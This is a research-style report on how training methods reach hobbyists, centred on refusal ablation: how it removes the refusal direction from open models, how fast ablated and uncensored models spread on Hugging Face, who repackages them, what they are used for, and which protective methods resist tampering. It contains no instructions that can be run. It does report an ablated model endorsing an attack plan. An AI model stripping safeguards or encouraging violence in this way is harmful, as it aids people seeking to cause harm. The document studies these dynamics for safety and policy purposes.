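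Few of the alternatives to TRL suit hobbyists. In March 2026 the library verl had more GitHub stars than TRL, 20,200 against 17,800, but only about a thirtieth of the downloads. Hugging Face considers verl much harder to set up than TRL, which runs on a single GPU. Hugging Face also examined sixteen libraries that generate answers and train at the same time, an approach for large clusters, and found that few supported LoRA well. For most hobbyists, a method becomes available when TRL adds it, or when Unsloth or Axolotl inherits it from TRL. But TRL has more than 75 methods, so most of them can't be in wide use.

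### When hobbyists come first

Hobbyists sometimes publish a method before researchers do. The first LLaMA models could handle only 2,048 tokens at a time. They mark each token's position by rotating pairs of numbers through angles that grow along the text, and beyond token 2,048 some of these angles are new to the model. In June 2023 a hobbyist known as kaiokendev extended the limit by scaling down the positions, so that token 8,000 got the angles that token 2,000 had before. Researchers at Meta published the same idea within days and acknowledged the hobbyist's work as concurrent.

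Shrinking every position also blurs the difference between neighbouring words. At the end of June, a user called bloc97 posted a better version on the Reddit forum LocalLLaMA. It stretches the slow rotations, which track distant positions, and hardly touches the fast ones, which separate neighbours. Hobbyists could try it at once because it needed only a few lines of code and no training. The preprint *YaRN* developed the idea further about two months later. Its first author was bloc97, whose name is Bowen Peng.

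This went quickly because the people with the problem could also test the solution. Anyone with a LLaMA model and a long document could see whether it worked. Few hobbyists could have invented GRPO that way, since Shao and colleagues needed 64 answers per question and about 144,000 questions to choose from.

### Are coding agents shortening the wait?

Writing a training program from a paper used to be one of the hardest steps in adopting a method, but coding agents can now do much of it. In *PaperBench*, published in April 2025, Starace and colleagues at OpenAI had agents reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without the original code, and graded the results on thousands of small requirements. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned 21% of the marks. On a smaller set of three papers, machine-learning doctoral students reached 41% in 48 hours, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1.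 Agents have improved greatly since then, so these early scores don't show what they can do now.

Library developers have begun to write documentation for AI agents as well as people. Hugging Face's index of papers includes a command for reading any of them in a terminal, described there as "particularly handy for coding agents". Unsloth's *Tutorial* on GRPO begins with a link to an index formatted for language models, and offers a plain-text copy of the page.

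Hugging Face also wants agents to run the training. People mostly judge a run by looking at curves and sample answers, which is hard for a beginner and harder for a program. In March 2026 the TRL team was planning warnings that identify the problem and suggest a fix. For example, if the rewards within every group are nearly identical, GRPO has nothing to learn from, and the warning would suggest revising the reward function. Such warnings would have helped hobbyists make up for DPO's missing recipe.

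Better coding agents have probably not shortened the library lag yet. In Pan's study, libraries added about as few new methods per quarter in early 2026 as in early 2025, although researchers were publishing far more. If writing code had been the main obstacle, better agents should have raised that number. Maintainers still have to decide whether to include a method and then maintain it for years, and agents may make this harder by increasing the amount of code they have to review.

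Coding agents could speed adoption more outside the libraries than within them. A hobbyist who can ask an agent to implement a paper doesn't have to wait for TRL to add the method, and the resulting code may never be published. Hobbyists would then get methods sooner even if libraries took as long as before to add them. Nobody appears to have measured this.

### Which causes matter most?

How soon a method gets into a library depends largely on whether a maintainer is interested in it. Rasul could add IPO and KTO quickly because he already knew the code. But a maintainer's interest doesn't guarantee that people will use the method, as the cases of ORPO and RLOO show.

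Having suitable data already available helps a method spread quickly, but it doesn't explain when the spread begins. GRPO needs only questions with known answers, and large collections of school and competition math problems had existed since 2021. DPO, by contrast, produced good models only after someone had built a suitable dataset.

Hardware limits who can use a method, but people lower the requirements when they have a reason to. Unsloth reduced GRPO's memory needs within a month of R1's release. Hobbyists had 24 GB cards before LoRA existed, but still waited for an open model worth adapting.

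The remaining factors are the showcase model and the benefit people can see in it, which are hard to separate. R1 provided both, and the contrast with RLOO suggests that together they mattered more than the algorithm or the library. The evidence is only a handful of cases, though. A famous model also attracts programmers who make the method cheaper to run, so some of the model's apparent effect is probably due to their work.

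QLoRA is the main exception. It hardly needed a showcase, because hobbyists were already running out of memory. A method that solves a problem people already have can spread on the day it comes out, but one that offers something new has to wait until somebody shows them why they would want it.

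## How did refusal ablation spread?

Hobbyists already wanted what refusal ablation offered, as they had with QLoRA. The first upload with a firm date came nine days after researchers described the method, and a popular tutorial came 47 days after the description.

In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, posted on a forum for AI alignment research, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported that refusal depends largely on one direction, or pattern, in a model's internal activity. They eventually found this in 13 open chat models, where suppressing the pattern stopped most refusals.

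The research team set out to do interpretability work, the study of what happens inside a model, not to remove safeguards. They first tried to trace the individual parts of the model that produce a refusal. That gave only a rough outline, so they looked for something simpler. They wrote that the pattern they found might represent harm or danger instead of refusal itself.

Later research has complicated this finding. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. The directions for refusals based on safety or content policy were fairly similar to each other, while those for refusing vague requests or requests beyond the model's abilities were less similar to them. Some components of refusal also remained after ablation, which may partly explain why ablated models still refuse some requests.

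### Nine days to the first upload

| Date in 2024 | Step | Days from the forum post | Days from the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April | Forum post | 0 | −51 |
| 6 May | Earliest upload with a firm date | 9 | −42 |
| 7 May | First dated upload with "abliterated" in its name | 10 | −41 |
| 13 June | Tutorial | 47 | −4 |
| 17 June | Preprint | 51 | 0 |

Hobbyists were teaching refusal ablation four days before the preprint appeared. The researchers had already described the method in a post, which they called a preview of a coming paper, and hobbyists worked from that.

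The first upload may have been a modified version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, which Featherless (2024), a company that hosts open models, lists as published on 6 May and intended purely for alignment research. But its name marks it as a third version, so its maker had probably tried at least twice before. Featherless dates a modified version of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 to the following day. That model's name includes "abliterated", apparently a blend of "ablated" and "obliterated". So within ten days hobbyists had working models and their own name for the method.

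The tutorial appeared on Hugging Face's website, and a user's activity page on Hugging Face later showed it with 457 upvotes.

Refusal ablation spread quickly for several reasons. The researchers published a demonstration with their post, so nobody had to reconstruct the method from a description. Ablation also involves no training run, so unlike with DPO, hobbyists didn't have to work out a training recipe. And Meta had released Llama 3, a model many people wanted to change, on 18 April, nine days before the post.

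Refusal ablation also reached users without going through PEFT or TRL. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied uncensored models on the Hub up to July 2025 and identified 548 made by ablation. The descriptions of 180 of these models named the script used, and only six different scripts appeared among them. A handful of programmers had therefore written the tools that most uploaders relied on, roughly as library maintainers did for LoRA and DPO.

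### Uncensored models before 2024

People had been removing refusals by ordinary fine-tuning for about a year before the forum post. In July 2023, Thompson (2023) reported in The New York Times on a wave of new chatbots without the usual guardrails. "This is about ownership and control," one developer had written in a blog post. Such developers typically took conversations with the refusals removed and used them to train an open model, so the model trained only on examples of compliance.

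Lin and colleagues found that the number of new uncensored models on the Hub rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. About three quarters of the models in the study are compressed copies of other uncensored models, so the number of times someone removed a safeguard is much smaller. The study also counts any model without proper safeguards, such as GPT-J and Zephyr, even if it never had any.

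The study dates the first 36 uncensored models to 2 March 2022, but the Hub's creation dates only begin that day, so these dates don't show when demand began. The growth from April 2023 is real, and its timing suggests a link to Alpaca-LoRA, which had shown amateurs how to fine-tune a language model at home the month before.

LoRA was the main tool for this early work. Lin and colleagues found 562 uncensored models whose uploaders described how they trained them. Of these, 358 were trained with LoRA, 134 with QLoRA, and only 39 by updating all the weights. The same things that delayed LoRA among hobbyists, mainly the lack of open models worth adapting, probably delayed uncensored models too.

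A second count, from Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), shows the same early demand. The number of safety-modified models on the Hub jumped after major releases, such as Llama 2 in July 2023 and the first Mistral models that autumn. The largest growth came in the second half of 2024, just after the ablation tutorial. The monthly figures don't show how much of that growth came from ablation, because they combine all methods and include compressed copies. Developers also released many new models in those months. Growth slowed in 2025, which Sokhansanj connects with fewer notable releases.

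For more than a year, ablation remained the less common method. Lin and colleagues found 1,620 uncensored models made by training or fine-tuning up to July 2025, three times the number made by ablation. Fine-tuning had been in use longer, so the totals don't show which method people preferred by then.

Ablation was not clearly better than fine-tuning at removing refusals. Lin and colleagues sampled twelve models made by each method and gave them 55 harmful requests. The fine-tuned models answered 78% of the requests and the ablated ones 68%, compared with 21% and 13%, respectively, for the models they came from. The samples were small, and the two groups started from different models. The test also counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as an answer, even a useless one. Still, these results don't suggest that people adopted ablation because it worked better; its advantage was that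 it took less work.

### Automation in November 2025

Until late 2025, anyone who wanted to ablate a model had to be comfortable with code and know something about how language models work internally. Then a programmer released a tool that automated the process.

The security company 10a Labs measured the effect in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). It counted original uncensored models on the Hub, excluding repackaged copies, from January 2024 to early March 2026. People published about 89 originals a month, by all methods, for the first 22 months and about 338 a month over the next four and a half. As a result, about 44% of the originals date from the last sixth of the period.

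10a Labs found no models made with the new tool in October 2025 and 132 in November, or 55.5% of that month's originals. The other 106 or so slightly exceeded the old monthly average for all methods combined, so the tool had added to the existing output without replacing it.

In early 2026 the tool's share was 54%. If its share was about the same throughout the four and a half months, people used it to make around 180 models a month, or nearly three quarters of the increase. The rest must have other causes, such as new models to modify. Some of the rest may also have been made with the tool but not identified as such, because 21% of the originals in the study carry no sign of the technique used.

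The cumulative number of accounts known to have published an original uncensored model also rose, from about 640 to at least 1,055. About 29 new producers a month appeared in the first 22 months and about 92 a month after that.

Just under half of the tool's users published only one model, compared with 69% to 75% of people who used fine-tuning. 10a Labs found that the tool's users averaged 4.6 models each, compared with 3.5 for people who ablated models with older software and 2.1 for those who fine-tuned on data without refusals. One account applied the tool to 72 model families in 79 days. Doing the same by fine-tuning would take a lot of work because each model requires a separate training run.

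These numbers are approximate. 10a Labs used a language model to sort the search results and did not check its accuracy against human judgement. The search also relied heavily on keywords, so models made with the new tool would be easier to find than those of earlier years if uploaders tend to mention the tool in their descriptions. That could exaggerate the jump, but it is very unlikely to account for all of it.

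By May 2026, ablated models outnumbered those whose makers had removed the guardrails in other ways, according to NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a story by the American broadcaster NPR, cites the research. Less than a year earlier, Lin and colleagues had found that only one in four such modified models were ablated. The two counts may follow different rules, but the change fits a sudden fall in the effort ablation requires.

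NPR also quotes Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, as saying that removing guardrails used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, and that now anybody with internet access and a $400 laptop can do it. Both claims seem exaggerated, since hobbyists were already publishing ablated models in May 2024 and a $400 laptop can't hold a large model in memory. But Schwartz is right that removing guardrails has become easier.

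Developers' motives had changed less than their methods. The tool's developer complained to NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable for an AI model. The developer quoted in The New York Times in 2023 had made a similar argument for ownership and control.

### Comparing 47 days with 18 months

LoRA took almost 18 months to reach its first well-documented amateur project, in which a programmer outside the original team applied the method and shared the result. Refusal ablation took 47 days to reach a tutorial that explained it to beginners. These figures measure different steps, so they don't show that methods for removing safeguards spread more than ten times as fast as ordinary ones.

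Refusal ablation took nine days to reach its first dated upload, while the comparable period for LoRA was 18 months. The difference is even larger by this measure, since LoRA took about sixty times as long.

But most of LoRA's 18-month lag passed before hobbyists had a model they badly wanted to change. When ablation arrived, open chat models, compression methods that needed little compute, and a large audience on the Hub already existed. If the lag is measured from when people had both a method and a reason to use it, LoRA's falls to less than four months for Stable Diffusion and about a day for Alpaca-LoRA, and ablation's spread no longer looks unusually fast.

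Ablation's first tutorial took 47 days to appear, while QLoRA had one within about a day. But QLoRA's inventors had prepared the launch with Hugging Face. DPO is a closer match because, like ablation, it depended on other people to write the instructions. Its first outside tutorial took 93 days, about twice as long as ablation's, but one pair of methods isn't enough to show that removing safeguards gave ablation any special advantage.

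About 18 months passed between the forum post and the tool that automated refusal ablation. LoRA took roughly as long to reach Ryu, but the match is a coincidence. How fast ablation spread depends a lot on the end point chosen. The first ablated models were available after nine days, but 18 months is a better estimate of how long it took before a person with little technical knowledge could make one.

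### Should the researchers have published?

Arditi and colleagues argued in the forum post that publishing added no new risk. Other researchers had already shown that people could undo safety training cheaply by fine-tuning a model on harmful examples, though ablation was simpler and cheaper still. They also pointed out that every chat model they had studied had a public base model, the version from before safety training.

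They also argued that the result was useful as further evidence that existing safeguards were fragile. They hoped it would help people decide whether to release the weights of more powerful models and encourage researchers to develop sturdier safety training.

The facts in the first argument were correct. Sokhansanj describes one team that used LoRA to remove most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. Another team made Llama 2 comply with nearly every unsafe request it had previously refused, in about an hour on a consumer graphics card. Anyone could also download an uncensored model in 2023 instead of modifying one.

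The point about base models is weaker, because a base model hasn't been trained to answer questions either. Someone who wants a helpful assistant that never refuses can't get one just by downloading a base model.

A cheaper method can add risk even when a cheap one already exists, because it can reach people who want an uncensored model but aren't willing to fine-tune one. The record suggests there were such people, since new producers began to appear about three times as fast when automation removed most of the remaining effort. Their obstacle had apparently been skill and patience more than money, and ablation required less of both than a $200 training run did.

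The number of uploads may be the wrong measure of ablation's effect, because a person with bad intentions needs only one capable uncensored model and doesn't have to make it. Fine-tuners would probably have uncensored every popular model anyway. Ablation may well have supplied the only uncensored versions of many obscure models, but few people use those. The method may therefore have made uncensored models more numerous and quicker to produce, while adding much less to what a determined person could already do. That seems plausible for 2024, but it is less reassuring for a powerful new model, because even a few weeks' delay before the first uncensored version might be useful.

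Withholding the result might not have achieved much either. The forum post lists several groups that had already found directions for harmfulness or refusal inside models. One had tried to use such a direction to prevent refusals, but the attempt failed when the model wrote free-form answers. With so many people this close, someone else would probably have found the result before long, though nobody can say whether that would have taken weeks or a year.

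The hopes in the second argument have only partly come true. People who make decisions about AI did learn that safeguards are fragile, but slowly. In late April 2026, two years after the post, NCITE demonstrated ablated models to members of the US House of Representatives, according to Michigan Public. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said it was frightening how readily available some of the software was. The new automated tool may have contributed as much to the demonstration as the original research did.

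There is less evidence that developers made their models harder to modify this way. In under three months, one user published modified versions of models from 72 families with a tool based on the same idea as the 2024 result. If most developers had changed their safety training in response to that result, the tool should have worked poorly on the models of late 2025. This evidence is indirect, because an upload doesn't prove that the model stopped refusing, but users would probably have soon lost interest in a tool that usually failed. Researchers have worked on safeguards that resist tampering. NPR mentions one approach, which filters material on biological weapons out of the training data, but in May 2026 it still described the evidence as early research.

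## How many models with safeguards removed are public, and who passes them on?

The upload figures that show how refusal ablation spread come from attempts to list every uncensored model on the Hub. The three large attempts, in order of data collection, gave totals of 11,598, 8,608 and 12,360. The totals differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. Each total probably includes a few thousand cases in which somebody removed a model's safeguards, and a much larger number of copies.

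### Three ways of counting

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj searched names, tags and descriptions on the Hub for 18 words and word stems, such as "uncensored". The search ended on 9 September 2025 and found 8,608 text models from 1,303 accounts. It missed models whose uploaders used none of the words. Because "roleplay" was on the list, it also included models made for interactive fiction that may never have had a safeguard removed.

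These models had 43.1 million downloads, not counting 837 models for which Sokhansanj could get no figure. By comparison, one popular unmodified model from Alibaba had 38.4 million by itself. Fewer than one in 200 models on the Hub were uncensored.

Lin and colleagues collected 17,104 models by searching for similar words, for the names of popular model families and in online directories. They then drew a graph linking each model to its parent models and training data. These links help identify uncensored models whose descriptions don't mention censorship but name a training set full of toxic text. The researchers trained a classifier on 1,218 uncensored models and 1,218 with safeguards, then used it to label the rest. As of 1 July 2025, it had found 11,598 uncensored models.

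The classifier got about 99% of the labelled examples right, compared with 74% for keyword matching. The researchers also ran 84 of the models labelled uncensored and confirmed that all of them were. The 99% may overstate the classifier's accuracy, because the examples with safeguards all came from companies and other established organisations, and it could have done well partly by telling those apart from hobbyists. One of its known mistakes was labelling an ordinary model uncensored because the description warned about unpredictable output.

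The study's broad definition matters more than these errors, because including models that never had safeguards greatly inflates the download count. The study's average of 15,461 downloads per model implies about 179 million in total, four times Sokhansanj's figure. The ten most downloaded models account for 85 million, and most of them are ordinary releases rather than uncensored models. One of the ten, a base model, had 20 million. The larger total is therefore a poor measure of how many people want a model with its safeguards removed.

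10a Labs counted only deliberately modified models. It searched for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything published by 15 prolific accounts. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 candidates and rejected 30% as irrelevant. It classified the rest as 3,471 originals, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges of several models and 178 training datasets. The error rate of this sorting is unknown. The count starts in January 2024, so it leaves out the first wave of uncensored models.

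| Study | Period covered | What it counted | Total | Compressed copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | March 2022 to 1 July 2025 | Text models without proper safeguards | 11,598 | 8,647 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | Up to 9 September 2025 | Text models matching keywords | 8,608 | At least 4,609 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Deliberately modified models, and datasets for making them | 12,360 | 8,164 |

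Without the compressed copies, Lin and colleagues' total falls to 2,951, fairly close to the 3,471 originals that 10a Labs found. The totals are close partly by chance, because 10a Labs used a narrower definition but covered eight more months, including the surge in uploads after a new tool automated refusal ablation. Still, both counts of distinct uncensored models are in the low thousands.

### Where the figure of 6,000 comes from

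A 2026 NPR story gave another count, over 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024. In the version published by Michigan Public, NPR says only that Hugging Face lists over 6,000 and doesn't explain how they were counted. The next sentence cites NCITE, but only for the comparison between ablated models and those uncensored by other methods.

NCITE's own figure is lower. In September, three months after the NPR story, NCITE (2026) wrote that more than 5,000 ablated models existed, up from none in 2023. It did not say how it counted them either. The lower figure could be an older count, come from a different search, or reflect uploaders having deleted some models.

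Both figures probably include repackaged copies. 10a Labs found 3,471 originals made by all methods up to early March 2026. At the most recent rate, about 1,000 more would have appeared by the end of May, for a total of about 4,500, well below 6,000.

### Do the models really refuse less?

An uploader can call a model uncensored without changing it much, so Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with an average of 80.0% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified ones.

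Sokhansanj had DeepSeek-R1 draft the 50 requests and then revised them by hand. He avoided well-known safety tests because hobbyists may have used them to train the uncensored models. Some requests would worry almost anyone, such as those for help making drugs or defrauding elderly people. Others were for racist arguments or political falsehoods. A large share concerned conduct that European or Chinese law restricts. Few people outside China would call some of these unsafe, such as the requests for a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty and for ways to organise an unsanctioned strike in Shenzhen.

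The 80% therefore does not measure how often the models gave dangerous help. The unmodified models already complied fairly often with some of the requests about Chinese rules. For harmful instructions, a category that included phishing, compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75%. This is better evidence that the modifications work on the requests people worry about most, although only three of the 50 requests were in this category. Compliance rose least for requests involving bias.

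GPT-5 graded the answers by sorting each into one of six categories. Full and partial compliance both counted as compliance, while error messages and nonsense counted as refusals. Sokhansanj checked the grading against 300 answers classified by hand, and GPT-5's grades matched on whether the model had complied in 99.7% of them. The open model Llama 3.3 matched in only 68.3%, so the choice of grader matters a great deal. GPT-5's grading looks reliable, but it measured whether a model complied, not whether its instructions would have worked.

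The comparison group was weak because one of its five unmodified models complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. Sokhansanj chose the 20 modified models to cover the main model families, preferring large and recent models that could still run on good consumer hardware, so they were not a random sample. Among those 20, larger models were no more compliant than smaller ones, and one with 14 billion weights ranked sixth for compliance.

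The September 2025 preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* gave 74.1% for modified models and 18.8% for unmodified ones. 10a Labs still cites the 74.1%. The revision widened the gap from 55 to 61 percentage points, which doesn't change the conclusion but suggests that the decimal places are unreliable.

Lin and colleagues' separate test gave a similar result when they combined all the methods. Uncensored models answered 69% of the harmful requests, compared with 23% for models with safeguards. The uncensored models answered requests about malware most often, at 89%, and requests for adult content least often, at 40%. The low figure for adult content is odd because erotic role-play is one of the most common purposes that uploaders mention. Software that looks for refusal phrases may misclassify fiction, which could explain the result.

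### Who makes the copies?

The person who removes a model's safeguards usually uploads the modified model at full size, which is too large for many home computers. Another user then compresses it, often to several different sizes, and publishes the results from a separate account. This second user doesn't alter the model's behaviour on purpose, and doesn't need to know how the first one changed it. Lin and colleagues found that the compressed models they tested answered about as many harmful requests as the models they were made from.

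10a Labs found an average of 2.4 such copies per original, but the number varied widely. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one account's 192 originals, or more than nine each. Everyone else's originals averaged just under two, and many obscure ones presumably have none.

Mostly different accounts make and repackage uncensored models. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts that made originals and at least 1,011 that published repackaged copies, but only 24% of the makers also repackaged models. Of the makers, 61% had published only one uncensored model, while the 22 most active had made 31% of all originals.

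Repackaging is far more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the copies. The largest, with 2,905 copies, takes requests from the public, has handled about 3,000 discussions, and automates much of the work. The second, with 936, picked models whose names or descriptions contained words associated with uncensoring. The third has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, and its 364 uncensored ones seem incidental. Repackagers don't need to coordinate with the people who made the originals, because the originals are public, and 10a Labs saw no sign that they did.

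Downloads are concentrated too. Sokhansanj found that five accounts received 60.6% of all tracked downloads of uncensored models, and 20 accounts received 85.8%. The article's abstract gives the 60% as the share of the "top 5%" of accounts. That must be a slip, because 5% of 1,303 accounts is 65, and just 20 accounts received 85.8%. 10a Labs repeats the "5%" and applies it to the number of models instead of downloads.

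It is less certain that most users download the compressed copies. Among the models whose format Sokhansanj could identify, 47.5% were compressed, but these had only 10.1% of the downloads. People who want to modify a model further need the full-size version, which may explain some of the difference. The download figures are also hard to reconcile, because Sokhansanj gives 2.76 million for the most common compressed format but 9.2 million for one account that mainly publishes compressed models. Copies make models available to more people, but nobody has a good measure of how many people use them.

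People mostly modify popular models. Models from Chinese developers were the base for 1% of new uncensored uploads in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and the share has since stayed between 43% and 51%. 10a Labs thinks this reflects the wide use of Alibaba's Qwen models rather than any special interest in Chinese models. About 41% of the uploads have 3 to 8 billion weights, small enough to run on ordinary graphics cards and laptops.

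### What happens when somebody deletes a model?

If the Hub deletes an original uncensored model, the compressed copies remain because they belong to other accounts. Each copy is a complete model that works without the original, and anyone who has downloaded one can upload it again. To remove the model from the Hub entirely, its staff would have to find every copy, including those whose new names don't mention the original.

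They would also have to do this on other websites. Lin and colleagues looked for their 11,598 models on five other hosting sites and found 3,826 of them, or 33%, on at least one. These sites often copy models from the Hub to enlarge their own collections, and deleting a model from the Hub doesn't remove these copies.

10a Labs supports this argument with the case of the second-largest repackager, whose profile and models disappeared from the Hub after the researchers collected their data. According to 10a Labs, the account's 936 models "continue to persist as downstream copies across the ecosystem". That is plausible, but 10a Labs describes no search for surviving copies. The account is also an imperfect example because it had published copies, not originals. When it disappeared, the Hub lost 936 copies at once, about 11% of the total. The originals were on other people's accounts, so anyone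 could compress them again.

This case suggests that supply could also be limited by acting against the accounts that repackage models. 10a Labs calls repackaging the narrowest point in the system, since acting against a few of these accounts would affect more models than acting against the same number of makers. The effect might not last, since the compression software is free. The three leading accounts dominate because they have automated the work, not because it is difficult. Closing them could make obscure models harder to run at home for a while, but someone else would probably repackage the popular ones within days. One of the three mostly converts ordinary models, which its users would also lose.

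So far, Hugging Face hasn't tried to screen uncensored models in advance. According to Lin and colleagues, its moderators act on user reports. Only 1,916 of the uncensored models in the study, about 17%, carried the site's label for content unsuitable for all audiences. Michigan Public reports that the developer of the tool that automates ablation is working to keep the tool publicly available in case hosting sites remove ablated models.

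### From models to applications

Programmers have built chatbots, writing aids and document search programs on uncensored models. Most people want applications like these rather than a bare model. 10a Labs searched GitHub and found 1,643 projects that included or recommended an uncensored model. About 30 new projects appeared each month in mid-2024, and between 140 and 188 appeared each month by late 2025.

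The increase began accelerating in mid-2025, several months before the automated ablation tool came out, so a larger supply of uncensored models can't have started it. 10a Labs instead points to a service that lets users install and start a model with one command, which had matured by then. 43% of the projects mention this service in their instructions, while 14% mention downloading directly from the Hub. 30% of the projects use one family of uncensored models, mainly because the service offers it by default.

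Ease of installation is a good explanation for why programmers chose those particular models, but we can be less sure that it caused the overall rise. Coding agents were improving quickly in 2025, and people were starting more AI projects of every kind. 10a Labs didn't compare the rise with growth in similar projects that used ordinary models, so some of it may have had nothing to do with uncensored models.

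General chatbots make up 37% of the projects, and security tools and document-processing programs make up 16% each. 10a Labs classed 411 projects (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were built for hacking, fraud, malware or content that depends on the lack of safeguards. It classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous. It classed none as harmless, however ordinary their purpose, because it treated the choice of an uncensored model as deliberate.

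Lin and colleagues had reached a much lower figure a year earlier. Two security professionals read the code and descriptions of 229 GitHub projects and judged 14 of them (6%) malicious. Of those 14, 11 were for erotic role-play and three for erotic storytelling; none was for hacking. Lin and colleagues considered most of the 229 projects to be benign programs for running a model on one's own computer. The true share may have risen since then, but the two teams also used different criteria, so the range from 6% to 25% is better treated as disagreement between them than as a trend.

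Most of these projects seem to have attracted little attention. The 1,643 had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark, an average of about seven each. Commercial websites reach more users. Lin and colleagues found 52 that ran on uncensored models, most of them for erotic role-play. One had more than 14,000 active users and charged at least $19.99 a month for membership. Nearly half of the 52 broke a model's licence by using the model commercially.

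The researchers found less on criminal forums. They searched three and identified 32 posts about uncensored models. Most of the posts advertised applications, and in the rest experienced users explained how to set up a free alternative to the paid criminal chatbots. The small count may understate interest in these models, because a post can have many readers and people can download a model without posting about it.

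### What people use them for

Refusal training is imperfect, and some people have good reasons to avoid it. A security researcher may need to see how an attack works to stop it, and a model with safeguards can't distinguish that researcher from a criminal. Schwartz, the head of Alice, told NPR that uncensored models help with such research and with catching offenders. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, said the police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Lin and colleagues also found 390 models whose descriptions mention medical advice or anatomy, subjects on which ordinary models sometimes refuse harmless questions.

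The ablation tool's developer compares a language model to a search engine and says that criminals use AI because it is a tool. He also warns that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

Hunter worries less about the information chatbots provide than about the encouragement they can give. He told NPR that some ablated models respond to a bombing plan with cheerful praise, which could push someone who has nobody else to talk to toward violence. NCITE reports that at its demonstration in September, a congressional staff member asked a model for an attack plan and then asked whether to carry it out, and the model's reply was yes. One exchange doesn't show how often this happens, but it illustrates a risk that the comparison with a search engine leaves out.

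There is little evidence on how often people use uncensored models to commit crimes, because the models run on private computers. NPR's examples include a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on Trump Tower, and a forum user looking for help with scam calls. The House Homeland Security Committee's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026) reports NCITE's finding that extremists are increasingly turning to uncensored models, but gives no numbers.

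Tech Against Terrorism (2026), a counterterrorism organisation, has recorded more than 30 public cases of terrorists or violent extremists using AI. The list covers AI in general, so it doesn't show how many cases required an uncensored model, and many may not have. In July 2026 the organisation published a benchmark of requests for help with terrorism. In the pilot run, two models without safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. But across all 27 models, most of which still had their safeguards, about a third of the answers gave real help beyond what a web search would find. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher instead of admitting they wanted to cause harm.

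An uncensored model therefore adds less to what a persistent person can obtain than a figure of 100% suggests, but it does offer privacy. The director of Tech Against Terrorism agrees with sceptics that terrorists usually prefer cheap, simple and familiar tools to advanced ones, but replies that an ablated model on a private computer is close to that kind of tool. The organisation still opposes a ban on open models, and would rather act on how developers evaluate them and how websites distribute them.

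## Do methods that protect models spread as fast as methods that remove protection?

Protective methods mostly spread more slowly. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make an open model's safeguards survive after release, but none is known to have caught on with hobbyists as LoRA and refusal ablation did. Outside researchers broke the best-known method about four months after its preprint appeared. Companies use safety classifiers, but these can't protect downloaded weights. Some companies now also remove dangerous material from their training data, which is harder to undo but works only for some dangers.

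### How the protective methods work

In data filtering, the developer removes dangerous material from the text before the main training, so the model never learns it. Anyone who wants the model to have that knowledge must add it through further training.

Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge that a model already has. The developer collects some text the model should forget and some it should remember. When a model reads text, it produces a pattern of internal activity, which is a long list of numbers. Unlearning methods such as RMU (2024) adjust the model's weights until dangerous text produces something close to random noise, while ordinary text produces much the same pattern as before. RepNoise, also from 2024, applies this idea to harmful requests.

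Circuit breakers (2024) also leave the patterns for ordinary text alone, but they turn the pattern for dangerous text to a right angle with the original. For example, (1, 2) and (2, −1) are at a right angle because 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0. Later parts of the model should then be unable to detect the original information. The training program makes this change with LoRA adapters in several layers.

Tamper-resistant training prepares a model for attacks by simulating them. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced the best-known version, TAR, in August 2024. They first apply an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. The training program then copies the model, briefly fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would, and checks how much dangerous knowledge has returned. It adjusts the original model so that a similar attack would recover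 less, and repeats the process 750 times. The aim is to find weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[L_safe(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_keep(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, and E is the average over such attacks. L_safe is small when the attacked model still spreads its predictions widely over possible continuations of a dangerous text. L_keep is small when the model before the attack still handles ordinary text well. Without L_keep, the program could succeed by filling the model with random numbers, and the model would resist every attack but be useless. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two terms, and were 4 and 1 for biology.

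It would take too much computation to work out exactly how each original weight affects the result of an attack, so the program calculates how the attacked copy's weights should change and makes the same changes to the original.

A safety classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard from 2023, is a separate model that labels requests or replies as safe or unsafe. A company can block whatever the classifier flags, but home users can leave the classifier out.

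| Method | Example and date | In TRL's index or PEFT's overview | Example of a released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | *Deep Ignorance*, August 2025 | No | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Unlearning | RMU and RepNoise, 2024 | No | RepNoise's own version of Llama 2 |
| Circuit breakers | 2024 | No | The inventors' version of Llama 3 |
| Tamper-resistant training | TAR, August 2024 | No | The inventors' versions of Llama 3 |
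| Safety classifiers | Llama Guard, 2023 | No | Llama Guard itself, which runs beside another model |

The TAR preprint links to working code, and the team published protected models. No major developer appears to have announced a model trained with TAR.

### None of TRL's 72 entries

Hugging Face's index of the papers that TRL supports has 72 entries, and none is a method for making safeguards harder to remove. The company's overview of PEFT names 13 methods, and none of them is for protection either, though the overview doesn't list everything in PEFT.

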